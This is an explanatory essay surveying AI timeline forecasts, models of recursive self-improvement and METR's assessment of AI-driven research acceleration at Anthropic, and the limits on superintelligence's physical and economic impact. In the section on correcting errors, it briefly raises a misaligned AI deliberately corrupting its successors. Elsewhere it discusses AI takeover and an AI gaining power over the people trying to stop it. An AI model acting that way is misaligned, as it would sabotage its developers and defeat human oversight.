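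The individual results were mixed. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, the prediction for mid-2025 was 85% and the best score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, but its valuation was below the prediction. Coding uplift was lower than predicted, mainly because the authors had reduced their estimate of its starting level. Most of the qualitative predictions for 2025 held up, including AI agents that were impressive but unreliable. A prediction for mid-2026, that the Chinese government would merge its companies' AI projects and prioritise computing power, appears to have been wrong. The single figure for pace depends on how these different results are averaged. The authors obtained 75% or more when they averaged over individual predictions instead of categories, and by August 2026 they put the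 range at 70 to 90%.

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, moved the median forecasts earlier again, by about a year and a half. New models had continued the fast trend in time horizons, and both forecasters shortened their estimates of the doubling time, Kokotajlo from 5.5 months to four and Lifland to four and a half. Kokotajlo, impressed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, also cut the time horizon he thought necessary for automated coding from three years to one.

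In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added the methods based on uplift and revenue. All three methods gave similar dates, which made the forecasters somewhat more confident. But they had chosen the inputs themselves, and acknowledged that they might have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. Their 80% intervals for an automated coder still differed greatly. Kokotajlo's ran from January 2027 to April 2030, Halstead's from January 2027 to January 2050, and Lifland's from June 2027 to October 2070.

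The same update changed what the AI Futures Project was forecasting. The group had not made clear whether its forecasts allowed for governments or companies slowing AI down, and its members had made different assumptions. From August on, its forecasts assume that development goes as fast as is technically possible. Medians from before and after the change are therefore not quite comparable, and the newer ones would need to be later to account for a pause.

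In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI alone accounted for a speed-up of 1.7 times. Even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4%. All the forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. They give a 35 to 65% chance that AGI, by their demanding definition, will arrive before 2028.

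The best argument for the new dates is that a superhuman researcher is likely by the end of 2027 if progress continues at its recent pace, without further acceleration. The group's other simple extrapolations give dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because several rely on data from Anthropic, some of which consists of employees' estimates of their own productivity. The group also kept only those simulations from its old model in which AI already speeds up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November 2026, which gave a median of February 2027. Those simulations were unlikely outcomes in a model that had just made a large error, and the group could not establish the cause of that error.

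*I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) makes a more basic objection, which is that METR's report concerns the automation of AI research. Many people with long timelines accept that AI may soon automate that research but doubt that this leads quickly to expertise in everything else, for which AI may need data from outside the laboratory. The report gives them no reason to change their minds about this. Tadepalli also distrusts the employees' estimates. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep the newest models rather than return to an older one, and the median answers were 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its staff. Tadepalli calculates that this corresponds to working about 1.3 times as fast, far below the figures of 7 or more that other analyses took from Anthropic's staff.

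Others agree with the direction of the change but not its size. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He thinks many people should have shortened their timelines months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been publicly describing their own acceleration. Tom Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, considers the report, taken at face value, strong evidence for shorter timelines.

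### Longer forecasts

In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025), Ege Erdil gave a median of about 20 years, or about 2045, for AI to become able to do all remote work. He noted that most people would find even this aggressive, and that the economist William Nordhaus thought AI might need more than 100 years to surpass almost everyone at almost everything. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) tracks how prominent forecasters' medians have changed since 2023, with Kokotajlo at the early end and Erdil at the late end.

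Fast progress on benchmarks does not refute Erdil's forecast. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* points out that a person can have long timelines without expecting slow progress on benchmarks, because they may think benchmarks reveal little about how close AI is to doing real work. Epoch AI considers this a crucial difference between Lifland and Mechanize, the company Erdil co-founded. If that is right, even a perfect score on every existing benchmark would leave much of their disagreement unresolved, and only AI's performance in actual jobs could settle it.

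The 2023 survey's median of 2047 is close to Erdil's date but deserves less weight as a current forecast. Researchers answered the survey before AI agents could do useful work alone, and the median had moved by thirteen years since the previous survey.

### How recent forecasts have done

It is too early to score forecasts of superintelligence, but in October 2026 Todd compared predictions from the previous 18 months about the progress leading up to it with what had happened. He concluded that almost everyone had underestimated progress. Superforecasters (generalists with outstanding records on short-range questions) and the general public underestimated it the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they said would happen in six months took six to 18 months.

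| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics | Todd: 32% by end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

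Todd forecast faster progress than most people did, but he still gave only a 7% chance that AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics by the end of 2027. He attributes his early errors to assuming that the faster progress since 2024 would partly return to the older trend, and to misreading how benchmark scores rise. A move from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as a move from 10% to 20%, so a test on which AI barely scores may be only a few such gains from being solved.

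Some forecasts were too high. Forecasters expected a best score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025, but it was 81%. Todd's median revenue forecast of $225 billion by the end of 2026 may also have been too high. He and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now. This matters for longer forecasts because it fits the view that test scores can rise much faster than AI's effect on actual work.

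Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" by early 2027 will soon be a harder test of the company leaders' record. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Greenblatt gave the company some credit for making a prediction at all but thought it unlikely to come true, and wished that Anthropic had also said what it expected to happen before then. By Todd's rule of thumb, powerful AI could arrive later than Anthropic predicted and the prediction could still be closer than the superforecasters' forecasts.

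### How far to trust a median

Kokotajlo's median forecast for the arrival of AGI was 2070 in 2018, 2027 at the end of 2022 and December 2030 in January 2026. Lifland's was 2060 in 2021, 2031 in April 2025 and 2035 by the end of that year. By November 2026, they and their colleagues gave roughly even odds that AGI would arrive before 2028.

A careful forecaster can still change a probability by a large amount. If consistent forecasters expected their probability to rise or fall, they would have reason to change it already, so today's probability must equal the average of those they expect to hold later. Someone who gives an event a probability p therefore has at most a p/q chance of ever raising it to q. If a forecaster gave 15% to a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, their chance of ever raising it to 50% would be at most 0.15/0.5, or 30%. One such jump is unremarkable, but several large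 swings in opposite directions within two years are much less likely, and suggest that the forecasters trusted their latest model or the latest data too much.

Forecasts should change with new evidence about AI, which caused most of the changes in 2026. But correcting a single model in December 2025 moved its output by up to five years, with little change in the evidence. Until a model has held up under several such checks, its median could easily be wrong by that much in either direction, so a median stated to the month is far more precise than current knowledge justifies.

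The early end of the range has been steadier. Between December 2025 and August 2026, Lifland's median for an automated coder moved forward by more than two years and his 90th percentile by about 15 years, but his 10th percentile stayed around mid-2027. Someone who planned around his median in January 2026 would have expected about six years to pass before AI could take over the coding, although Lifland gave a 10% chance that it would happen within 18 months.

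## How fast AI could improve once it does AI research

Good's intelligence explosion depends on recursive self-improvement, a feedback loop in which AI builds better AI, which builds still better AI. This loop could greatly speed up AI progress, or it could gradually stop. Better AI does more research, but researchers tend to make the easiest discoveries first, so each improvement takes more work than the last. The speed of progress depends on which effect is stronger.

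### Returns to research

A simple model combines both effects into one number, r, which is how many times software quality doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Software quality is how much useful work AI does on a given stock of chips, and cumulative effort is all the research done so far. If r is 2, doubling cumulative effort quadruples quality, while if r is 0.5, cumulative effort has to quadruple for quality to double.

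Suppose that AI does all the research, that the stock of chips is fixed, and that the amount of research per month is proportional to software quality. Cumulative effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r) for each doubling of quality, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before. But software that is twice as good also does research twice as fast. Each doubling therefore takes

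2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^((1−r)/r)

times as long as the last. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the model gives these times:

| r | Second doubling | Third doubling | Ten doublings (about a thousandfold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 24 months | 48 months | 1,023 years |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| 2 | 8.5 months | 6 months | 3.3 years |

If r is 2, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many would fit into 41 months. Nobody expects software to become infinitely good, so the model must stop being accurate before then. The results are also very sensitive to r near 1. Ten doublings take about 25 years if r is 0.8 and about six years if r is 1.2.

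Estimates of r are far too imprecise to settle this. Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, used a median of 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6. The second doubling would take about 34 months at the low end of that range and about seven months at the high end. They guessed that once AI fully automates AI research, there is a 60% chance that AI will make more than three years of progress, at recent rates, in under a year, and a 20% chance that it will make more than ten years of progress in that time.

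### Why the length of each cycle matters

Many economists' models of the loop have the form dA/dt = kA^p, where A is AI's capability and p measures how strongly capability feeds back into its own growth. The model above is a special case with p = 2 − 1/r, so p is above 1 exactly when r is. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord 2026) shows how such models derive p from two kinds of friction. Doubling the number of researchers working at the same time less than doubles their output, because they duplicate each other's work. Ideas also get harder to find. An explosion requires the benefit of extra AI labour to outweigh both.

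In these models, any p above 1 leads to infinite capability at a finite date, called a singularity. Ord shows that the singularity results from the choice of formula. If dA/dt is proportional to A × log(A), capability eventually grows faster than any exponential but remains finite at every date. That could happen if A is the number of AI researchers and each contributes slightly more when it has more colleagues to learn from.

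His more important objection is that AI improves in steps. A developer has to design, train and test a model before that model can help build the next one. Ord calls the time for one trip around the loop the generation time, and proves that a singularity requires two things:

- the generation times shrink fast enough that infinitely many of them add up to a finite total;
- capability eventually passes every finite level as the generations go by.

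In a model that Ray Solomonoff published in 1985, AI takes over the work of making computers faster. The first doubling of speed takes two years. The next takes one year, because the digital researchers now think twice as fast, and the one after that takes six months. The doubling time keeps halving, so the singularity comes after four years. If each cycle of improvement had a minimum length, there would be no singularity, however much each cycle achieved.

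Ord thinks there is very likely a minimum time that each generation of improvement must take. Some loops take seconds, such as an AI rewriting the software tools around it, but they cover only a small part of what makes AI better and would soon run out of improvements. Better methods for the main stage of training take months to pay off, and a successor to today's chip-making technology could take decades. Suppose that each generation doubles software quality, that r is 2, and that no generation can take less than three months. The generations then take 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 and 3 months, and stay at 3. Growth does not become infinite, but it still speeds up enormously, with software quality rising from a 2-fold improvement a year at the start to a steady 16-fold.

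Ord expects progress to start at human speed, accelerate for a period as the growth rate itself rises, settle into fast but steady exponential growth, and finally plateau. The plateau could be well below the limits of intelligence, because today's type of chip or neural network might reach its limits first, or AI might lack training data for some skills. Models of this process mostly describe how efficiently AI runs, and doubling efficiency provides twice as many AI researchers of the same ability. Ord points out that there is still no good model of a true intelligence explosion, in which the researchers also get cleverer.

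This makes an explosion hard to recognise while it is happening. If monthly growth went from 10% to 20% to 30% and kept rising by ten percentage points a month, it would never reach a singularity, even though it looks as if it would. Whether an explosion occurs depends on how the loop behaves over its whole course, so measurements over a short period can't confirm or rule one out without strong assumptions.

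### Software, chips and factories

If the software feedback loop stalls, other feedback loops could keep AI improving. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and Will MacAskill, 2025) classifies intelligence explosions by how much of the production process AI automates. In a software explosion, AI improves algorithms and data while using existing chips. In an AI-technology explosion, it also designs better chips. In a full-stack explosion, it runs the whole supply chain, including the factories that make the chips.

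The software loop needs no new buildings or machines, so it could start first and run fastest. But it can sustain itself on a fixed stock of chips only if its returns are high enough. The wider loops also add hardware, so they could continue even if r for software were below 1. They would be slower and more visible because they require new factories. A larger industrial explosion could therefore follow years after a software explosion fizzled out.

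### Thorstad's case against an explosion

The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), doubts that growth in AI's intelligence would accelerate for long enough to leave human intelligence far behind. He thinks such an extraordinary claim needs correspondingly strong evidence, and that its defenders have not provided it.

One of his main reasons is that good ideas get harder to find. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that by 2014, doubling the density of computer chips took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. This is strong evidence of diminishing returns, but r already accounts for them. Between 1971 and 2014, chip density doubled about every two years, or about 21 times, while research effort doubled only about four times, so r was about 5. Chip research could have sustained an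 explosion if chips had been able to do the research and nothing else had held them back. Diminishing returns therefore do not by themselves keep r below 1, but the chip data do not show that r for AI software is above 1.

Thorstad also argues that huge increases in computing power have often produced only modest gains in performance. For example, the ratings of chess programs rose roughly in a straight line while computing power grew exponentially. Ord replies that chess ratings are logarithmic, so the same progress is exponential when measured by a program's odds of beating a fixed opponent. Neither scale is clearly the right one for intelligence, so this evidence is weaker for both sides than it first seems.

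Thorstad's other objections are harder to answer with mathematics. One is that a process can go no faster than its slowest essential part, and another is that physical limits eventually stop every kind of growth. Ord agrees about the limits, but notes that AI could become dangerous long before it reaches them. If automation only made research ten times faster, with no further acceleration, there would still be a decade of progress every year. Thorstad's argument is stronger against the idea that growth must continue until AI is vastly superior to people in everything than against the possibility of a few years' progress in a single year.

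### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence about whether the loop has started comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Between 12 August and 29 October, METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time employees working inside Anthropic. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of AI models for the work. The data covered unreleased models, but METR neither requested nor received access to those models, as Brinsa notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026).

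Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence for this is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
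| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |

The confidence interval understates the uncertainty because it covers only the error in each model's score, and METR found that most of the alternative analyses fit the data about equally well. METR offers two possible reasons the figure is lower when all developers are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. Or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are, in which case the comparison could be misleading. An unusually slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 could also have exaggerated the change.

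The public models' scores alone could reflect a single jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, followed by progress at the old rate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, considers that explanation untenable now that the data include newer, unreleased models. Before the assessment, *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* had suggested that an unusually large amount of training compute might explain the first Mythos model's jump, in which case progress would later slow down again. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration.

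METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but calls this judgement substantially uncertain. It thinks other factors played a large part in late 2025. One Anthropic researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but now try far more ideas with AI's help. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although staff described early signs of this. METR therefore found an early form of recursive self-improvement, in which people work much faster with AI.

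Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said this information could speed up other developers. It also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed the person's work. Because METR kept control of its conclusions and could state where redactions mattered, the twofold estimate deserves more weight than a company's own claim, but less than a result others can reproduce.

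### Other figures from Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's own figures range from under 2 times to more than 45 times because they measure different things. The largest are for code output. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–24. According to the news site Infobae, the company's October securities filing put daily code per engineer in the third quarter at over 45 times the 2024 level. The baselines differ, but useful work can hardly have grown severalfold in one quarter, so the amount of code must be a poor guide to progress.

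Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to estimate how much the eightfold increase speeds up research. If each line of code is as useful as before, every standard economic model he tried implies that a researcher's total output more than doubles. Others at METR disagree with him. The speed-up has also been difficult to measure directly. In METR's trial in early 2025, AI made experienced programmers take 19% longer to complete their tasks. METR (2026) thought AI was probably speeding programmers up more by early 2026, but could not say by how much, partly because it had cut participants' pay, which changed who volunteered.

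In informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff put their personal speed-up at about 12 times on average. This is not necessarily at odds with a twofold pace for the company. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works through the difference in three steps:

1. AI progress comes from better algorithms and from more training compute. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast for total progress to double. Allowing for uncertainty about the speed-up, she uses 2 to 3.
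2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two are about equally important, labour has to speed up by the square of that figure, or about four to nine times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the speed-up needed after several months of this is higher still, perhaps ten times.

Her result is close to what the staff reported, but both numbers are uncertain. The polls were emoji votes, and the second step depends on an assumption about experiments that could easily be wrong.

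Anthropic also estimated, using ratings from its own models, that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. In its public August risk report, the company wrote that AI was making research significantly faster "but not yet by a factor of 2", the level its safety policy counts as dramatic acceleration. According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but said they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Cotra thinks Anthropic has now crossed it.

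Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October that it had found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, 2026). Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company attributed the above-trend score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing power and investment. By late November, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, was calling recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains.

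Each company could be right about its own progress. Anthropic may have better models for research, or may have reorganised its work around them sooner. The two capability indexes also differ. The lower estimate for all developers would make sense if only some of them had sped up. The DeepMind report does show that AI can write most of a company's code without making its progress much faster.

### Possible bottlenecks

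Researchers need chips to test their ideas. AI can set up an experiment in an afternoon but then have to wait weeks for a training run. Cotra's calculation assumes that labour can partly replace experiments, for example if researchers choose them better or make them smaller. If it can't, AI labour can speed up research only up to a certain point.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration at Anthropic over the next year, although Anthropic redacted the details. But on Cotra's assumptions, quadrupling the earlier pace of progress, rather than doubling it, would require algorithms to improve 5.5 to 7 times as fast and labour to speed up 30 to 50 times, even without accounting for ideas getting harder to find. Limited computing power could therefore prevent a third doubling of the pace even if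 it had little effect on the first.

Running many more experiments helps little without the judgement to choose the right ones. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) answers several sceptics, including Cindy Wu, who argues that most of the work of making AGI is turning vague concepts into goals that an AI can pursue without gaming them. Patel replies that AI research has unusually good measures of success. An AI can check how well a new model predicts text it has not seen, how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game, or how many open mathematical problems it solves. Methods that researchers developed for one such test have often worked elsewhere. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, began as a way to improve translation.

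Patel's argument is convincing for improvements that show up quickly in a score, but weaker for decisions whose value becomes clear only after a long and expensive training run, or for qualities that no test captures well. Much of METR's evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, so it is weak evidence about such decisions or qualities.

Wu adds that someone has to produce the data and training tasks. Patel and Jerry Han, a Princeton student, compared data sets and model designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress in pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, than better designs did. Most of the improvement in data came from better filtering and from generating artificial data. Machine-learning researchers do that work without being experts in other fields, so AI that can do their job could do it too. This answers Wu's objection for text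 that already exists or that AI can generate, but it leaves open Tadepalli's objection about expertise that needs data from outside the laboratory.

Another of Patel's critics, who uses AI at work every day, sees nothing like the progress he describes. Patel agrees that current models are worse than people at almost everything, and says that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but cannot edit his videos. But he claims that AI good enough at the narrow job of AI research could make as much progress in one year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6, and that general ability would follow.

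In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) doubts that AI is close to doing even that narrow job. He compared extrapolations of METR's time horizon with internal data from OpenAI and Google on real research work. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times those in OpenAI's data and 41 times those in Google's. He also found that the time horizon in OpenAI's data grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predict. This is a serious problem for forecasts that rely on benchmarks, but less of one for METR's estimate of the current pace, since people can make faster progress with AI that handles only short tasks.

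If ideas get harder to find, the extra labour from AI has to keep growing just to maintain a faster pace. Cotra makes this point, but also shows how the process could sustain itself, since faster progress produces better AI, which supplies the extra labour. Her naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz reads METR as having found no strong diminishing returns so far, but one year of data from one company is too little to tell whether r is slightly above or slightly below 1. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR also warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the relevant abilities are getting harder to measure.

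AI has so far sped up research at one leading company despite these bottlenecks, but several of them could still keep the speed-up from growing much larger. A speed-up of a few times is well supported, while a hundredfold speed-up would require the bottlenecks in experiments, judgement and data to all ease together.

### Time to notice and correct errors

Faster progress leaves less time to correct mistakes. Suppose a developer needs six months to discover a dangerous fault in a model, trace its cause and train a replacement. In the r model with r at 0.5, the second doubling of software quality takes two years, so the correction comes early in that doubling. With r at 2, the fourth doubling takes about four months and the fifth takes three. By the time the developer understands the fault, the faulty model has helped to build something much more capable. Ord warns that a single misaligned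 AI in this position could deliberately corrupt all its successors. Big jumps between models would also make society more likely to skip the smaller accidents that might have prompted regulation.

An explosion could cause these problems even if it slowed down over time. If the first doubling took one month and r were only 0.5, the next would take two months and the one after that four. Progress would slow from the start, but software would still become eight times as good in seven months. In the first year, when people would have the least experience with such systems, the starting speed can matter as much as r.

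AI could speed up some of the corrections too. It can search for faults, run tests and do safety research, and if that work kept pace with capabilities, the shorter calendar time would matter less. But legislatures, courts and public debate will not move ten times faster just because AI research does. Even expert review is slow by comparison. METR's review of Anthropic's July models appeared on 5 November, nearly four months later. At twice its old pace, Anthropic would have made seven or eight months' worth of progress in that time.

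In September, while METR was still at work, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). Ord's list of possible restrictions includes a monthly limit on capability increases and compulsory pauses when AI reaches certain levels. He also suggests requiring leading developers to report their generation times. If a developer's generation time fell from six months to six weeks, regulators would know that a model would already have a successor by the end of any review that took longer than six weeks.

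## How far greater intelligence would change the physical world and the economy

AI research takes place mostly on computers, so AI could become extremely good at it and still change little elsewhere. Changing the physical world also takes experiments, machines, materials, permission and people willing to help. A superintelligence's power would depend on how well it could obtain these or do without them.

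### What thinking alone can achieve

Mathematics needs hardly any experiments. On a Sunday in July 2026, an AI model settled a problem that had been open since 1939, and the result had passed verification by the next morning (Roytburg 2026, *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’ as AI*). OpenAI's agents took 88 hours to find their proof for the Millennium Prize problem on the equations of fluid flow. A computer can check such a proof line by line, without waiting for an experiment. Software is similar where automatic tests can show that a program works.

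Medicine is much slower. In September 2026, the same month as OpenAI's proof, Insilico Medicine dosed the first patient in a Phase 3 trial of rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring that the company found with AI. The lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if things go well. A more intelligent AI might find a better drug, but doctors would still have to give it to patients and wait to see its effects. Suppose a drug takes ten years to develop, six of them in trials. An AI that did everything else instantly would cut development from ten years to six. If it also chose drugs that were less likely to fail, more of them would reach patients each year, but each would still take six years.

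Planning and persuasion fall in between, and how far AI could surpass people at them is disputed. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. More computation keeps improving play in chess, but they think well-trained teams with simple tools already come close to the best political forecasts that the available data allow.

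*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, Scott Alexander's reply for the *AI 2027* team at the AI Futures Project, argues that evolution never selected people for accurate forecasting, so there is no reason to think they are near the limit of that ability. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that human ability depends on tools and training more than on biology, and that people with AI tools would improve too. That improvement helps only if the tools remain under human control. Persuasion matters more than forecasting for existential risk, because an AI without robots needs people to do its physical work.

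### Intelligence and power

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI's effects depend on power, the ability to modify one's environment, rather than on intelligence. People with brains like ours lived for most of human history with stone tools. Their descendants became powerful by accumulating knowledge, machines and institutions. This weakens Bostrom's comparison between humans and gorillas, but only partly, because an AI trained on the written record starts with much of that knowledge.

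An AI does not start with authority. *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* points out that an American president is powerful because hundreds of millions of people consider the government legitimate, not because he is the best strategist in the country. In this view, power comes mainly from getting many people to cooperate, and games such as Go give a misleading picture of power because they reward only strategic reasoning.

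Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who are among the people most worried about superintelligence, accept part of this. On the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the page *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?* grants that gains in intelligence may not always translate directly into gains in power. But another page, *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, argues that even small intellectual advantages can become large practical ones, and that AI's advantages would probably not be small. It illustrates this with a rough comparison between transistors and neurons, in which AI thinks 10,000 times faster than a person. At that speed, an AI could do 27 years' worth of human thinking during a one-day experiment. It would spend nearly all its time waiting for results, but it could put a career's worth of thought into planning each experiment.

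*Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) questions the common assumption that a superintelligence's power would be practically unbounded, since any such system would have to obey the laws of physics. These limits are a good reason to doubt claims that it would be all-powerful. They are less reassuring about takeover, because an AI would only need more power than the people trying to stop it.

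### A century of progress in a decade

The most detailed argument for very large effects comes from MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. They think that once AI can replace human researchers, a century's worth of technological progress within ten years is more likely than not. Their argument has four steps:

1. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year.
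2. AI labour grows much faster. On trends up to early 2025, a given stock of chips could run about ten times as many copies of an equally capable model each year, and the computing power available for running models grew about 2.5-fold. Together that is 25-fold growth a year.
3. At some point, AI will do as much research as the world's roughly ten million human researchers. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this within two decades, and possibly much sooner.
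4. Even if growth in AI labour then slowed to fivefold a year, AI research effort would be about ten million times greater a decade later.

To convert effort into progress, they use a standard formula from the economics of growth:

growth rate of technology = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

Here S is research effort, A is the level of technology and α is a constant. The exponents represent the two kinds of friction in Ord's account: duplicated work (λ, which they set at 0.75) and ideas getting harder to find (β, set at 2.4). If S grows by 4% a year, technology eventually grows by 0.75 × 4% ÷ 2.4, or 1.25% a year. After a century at that rate, the economy produces about 3.5 times as much from the same labour and capital.

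Fitting this century of growth into a decade requires a rate of 12.5% a year. Research effort first has to jump by a factor of 10^(1/0.75), about 21.5, and then grow by 40% a year to offset the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. In total, it must increase about 620-fold over ten years (21.5 × 1.4^10), far less than the ten-million-fold increase in the fourth step.

This calculation treats research as pure thought. MacAskill and Moorhouse also consider less favourable assumptions, and extending their arithmetic gives the following requirements:

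| Assumption about physical work in research | Increase in research effort needed for a century in a decade |
|---|---|
| Research needs none | About 620-fold |
| Physical labour and equipment supply 30% of the input and do not grow | About 7,000-fold |
| More and more research has to wait for experiments done one after another | About 160,000-fold, even if ideas do not get harder to find |

In the last row, progress grows only with the logarithm of research effort. A ten-million-fold increase in effort makes progress about 13 times as fast, still enough to meet the goal. But if ideas also get harder to find, progress would probably fall short, and MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that under this model "the case no longer seems clear". Their conclusion therefore depends on how well extra thought can replace experiments, which nobody has measured for AI far beyond the human level.

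Some argue that greater intelligence can replace many experiments. AI could reanalyse existing data, simulate some experiments and spend the equivalent of millions of years designing the rest. They also argue that overall progress is an average across fields, so the slowest field does not hold back all the others. If fields that need few experiments supplied a fifth of all progress and became 50 times faster, overall progress would be more than ten times faster even if the other fields did not speed up.

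That decade would bring a century's worth of progress on average, but mostly in subjects such as mathematics and computing, with little more than the usual ten years' worth in medicine. The average could also fall again, because people often spend a smaller share of their income on something once it becomes very cheap, and further improvements in it then matter less to the economy. American agriculture, for example, became far more productive and now accounts for less than 1% of the country's output.

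Uneven acceleration would be dangerous even if every AI did what its makers intended. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening ten times faster. The atomic bomb falls on Hiroshima three months after the Manhattan Project begins, and the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. People do not think or negotiate any faster, so it is like living through the century at its real speed while being awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day.

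### Robots and factories that build more of themselves

Human labour has always limited how fast industry can grow, because extra machines are of little use without people to run them. If AI and robots could do nearly all of this work, they could build more robots, factories, power stations and chips, which could then be used to build still more. MacAskill and Moorhouse call this an industrial explosion and estimate its speed in two ways.

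One estimate of how fast robots could multiply starts from their price. In early 2025 the best humanoid robots cost about $100,000. A robot that works almost around the clock works about five times as many hours as a full-time employee, so if it replaced employees paid $50,000 a year, its work would be worth about $250,000 a year. After subtracting $25,000 a year for electricity, computing and wear, the robot would pay for itself in a little over five months. If owners reinvested all the income in more robots, the number of robots could double about every six months.

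The other is based on construction times. Suppose an automated factory can build another in two years, and three quarters of all automated factories are building more factories. The number of factories then grows by 75% every two years, so it doubles about every two and a half years.

Neither estimate gives a start date for the process. The robot calculation depends on having a machine that can fully replace a manual worker, whereas MacAskill and Moorhouse compared the general-purpose robots of early 2025 to an extremely drunk person in dexterity. If automated factories began with a thousandth of the world's industrial capacity, they would need ten doublings to match today's total. That would take 25 years at the factories' pace and five at the robots', though outside investment could speed up the first doublings.

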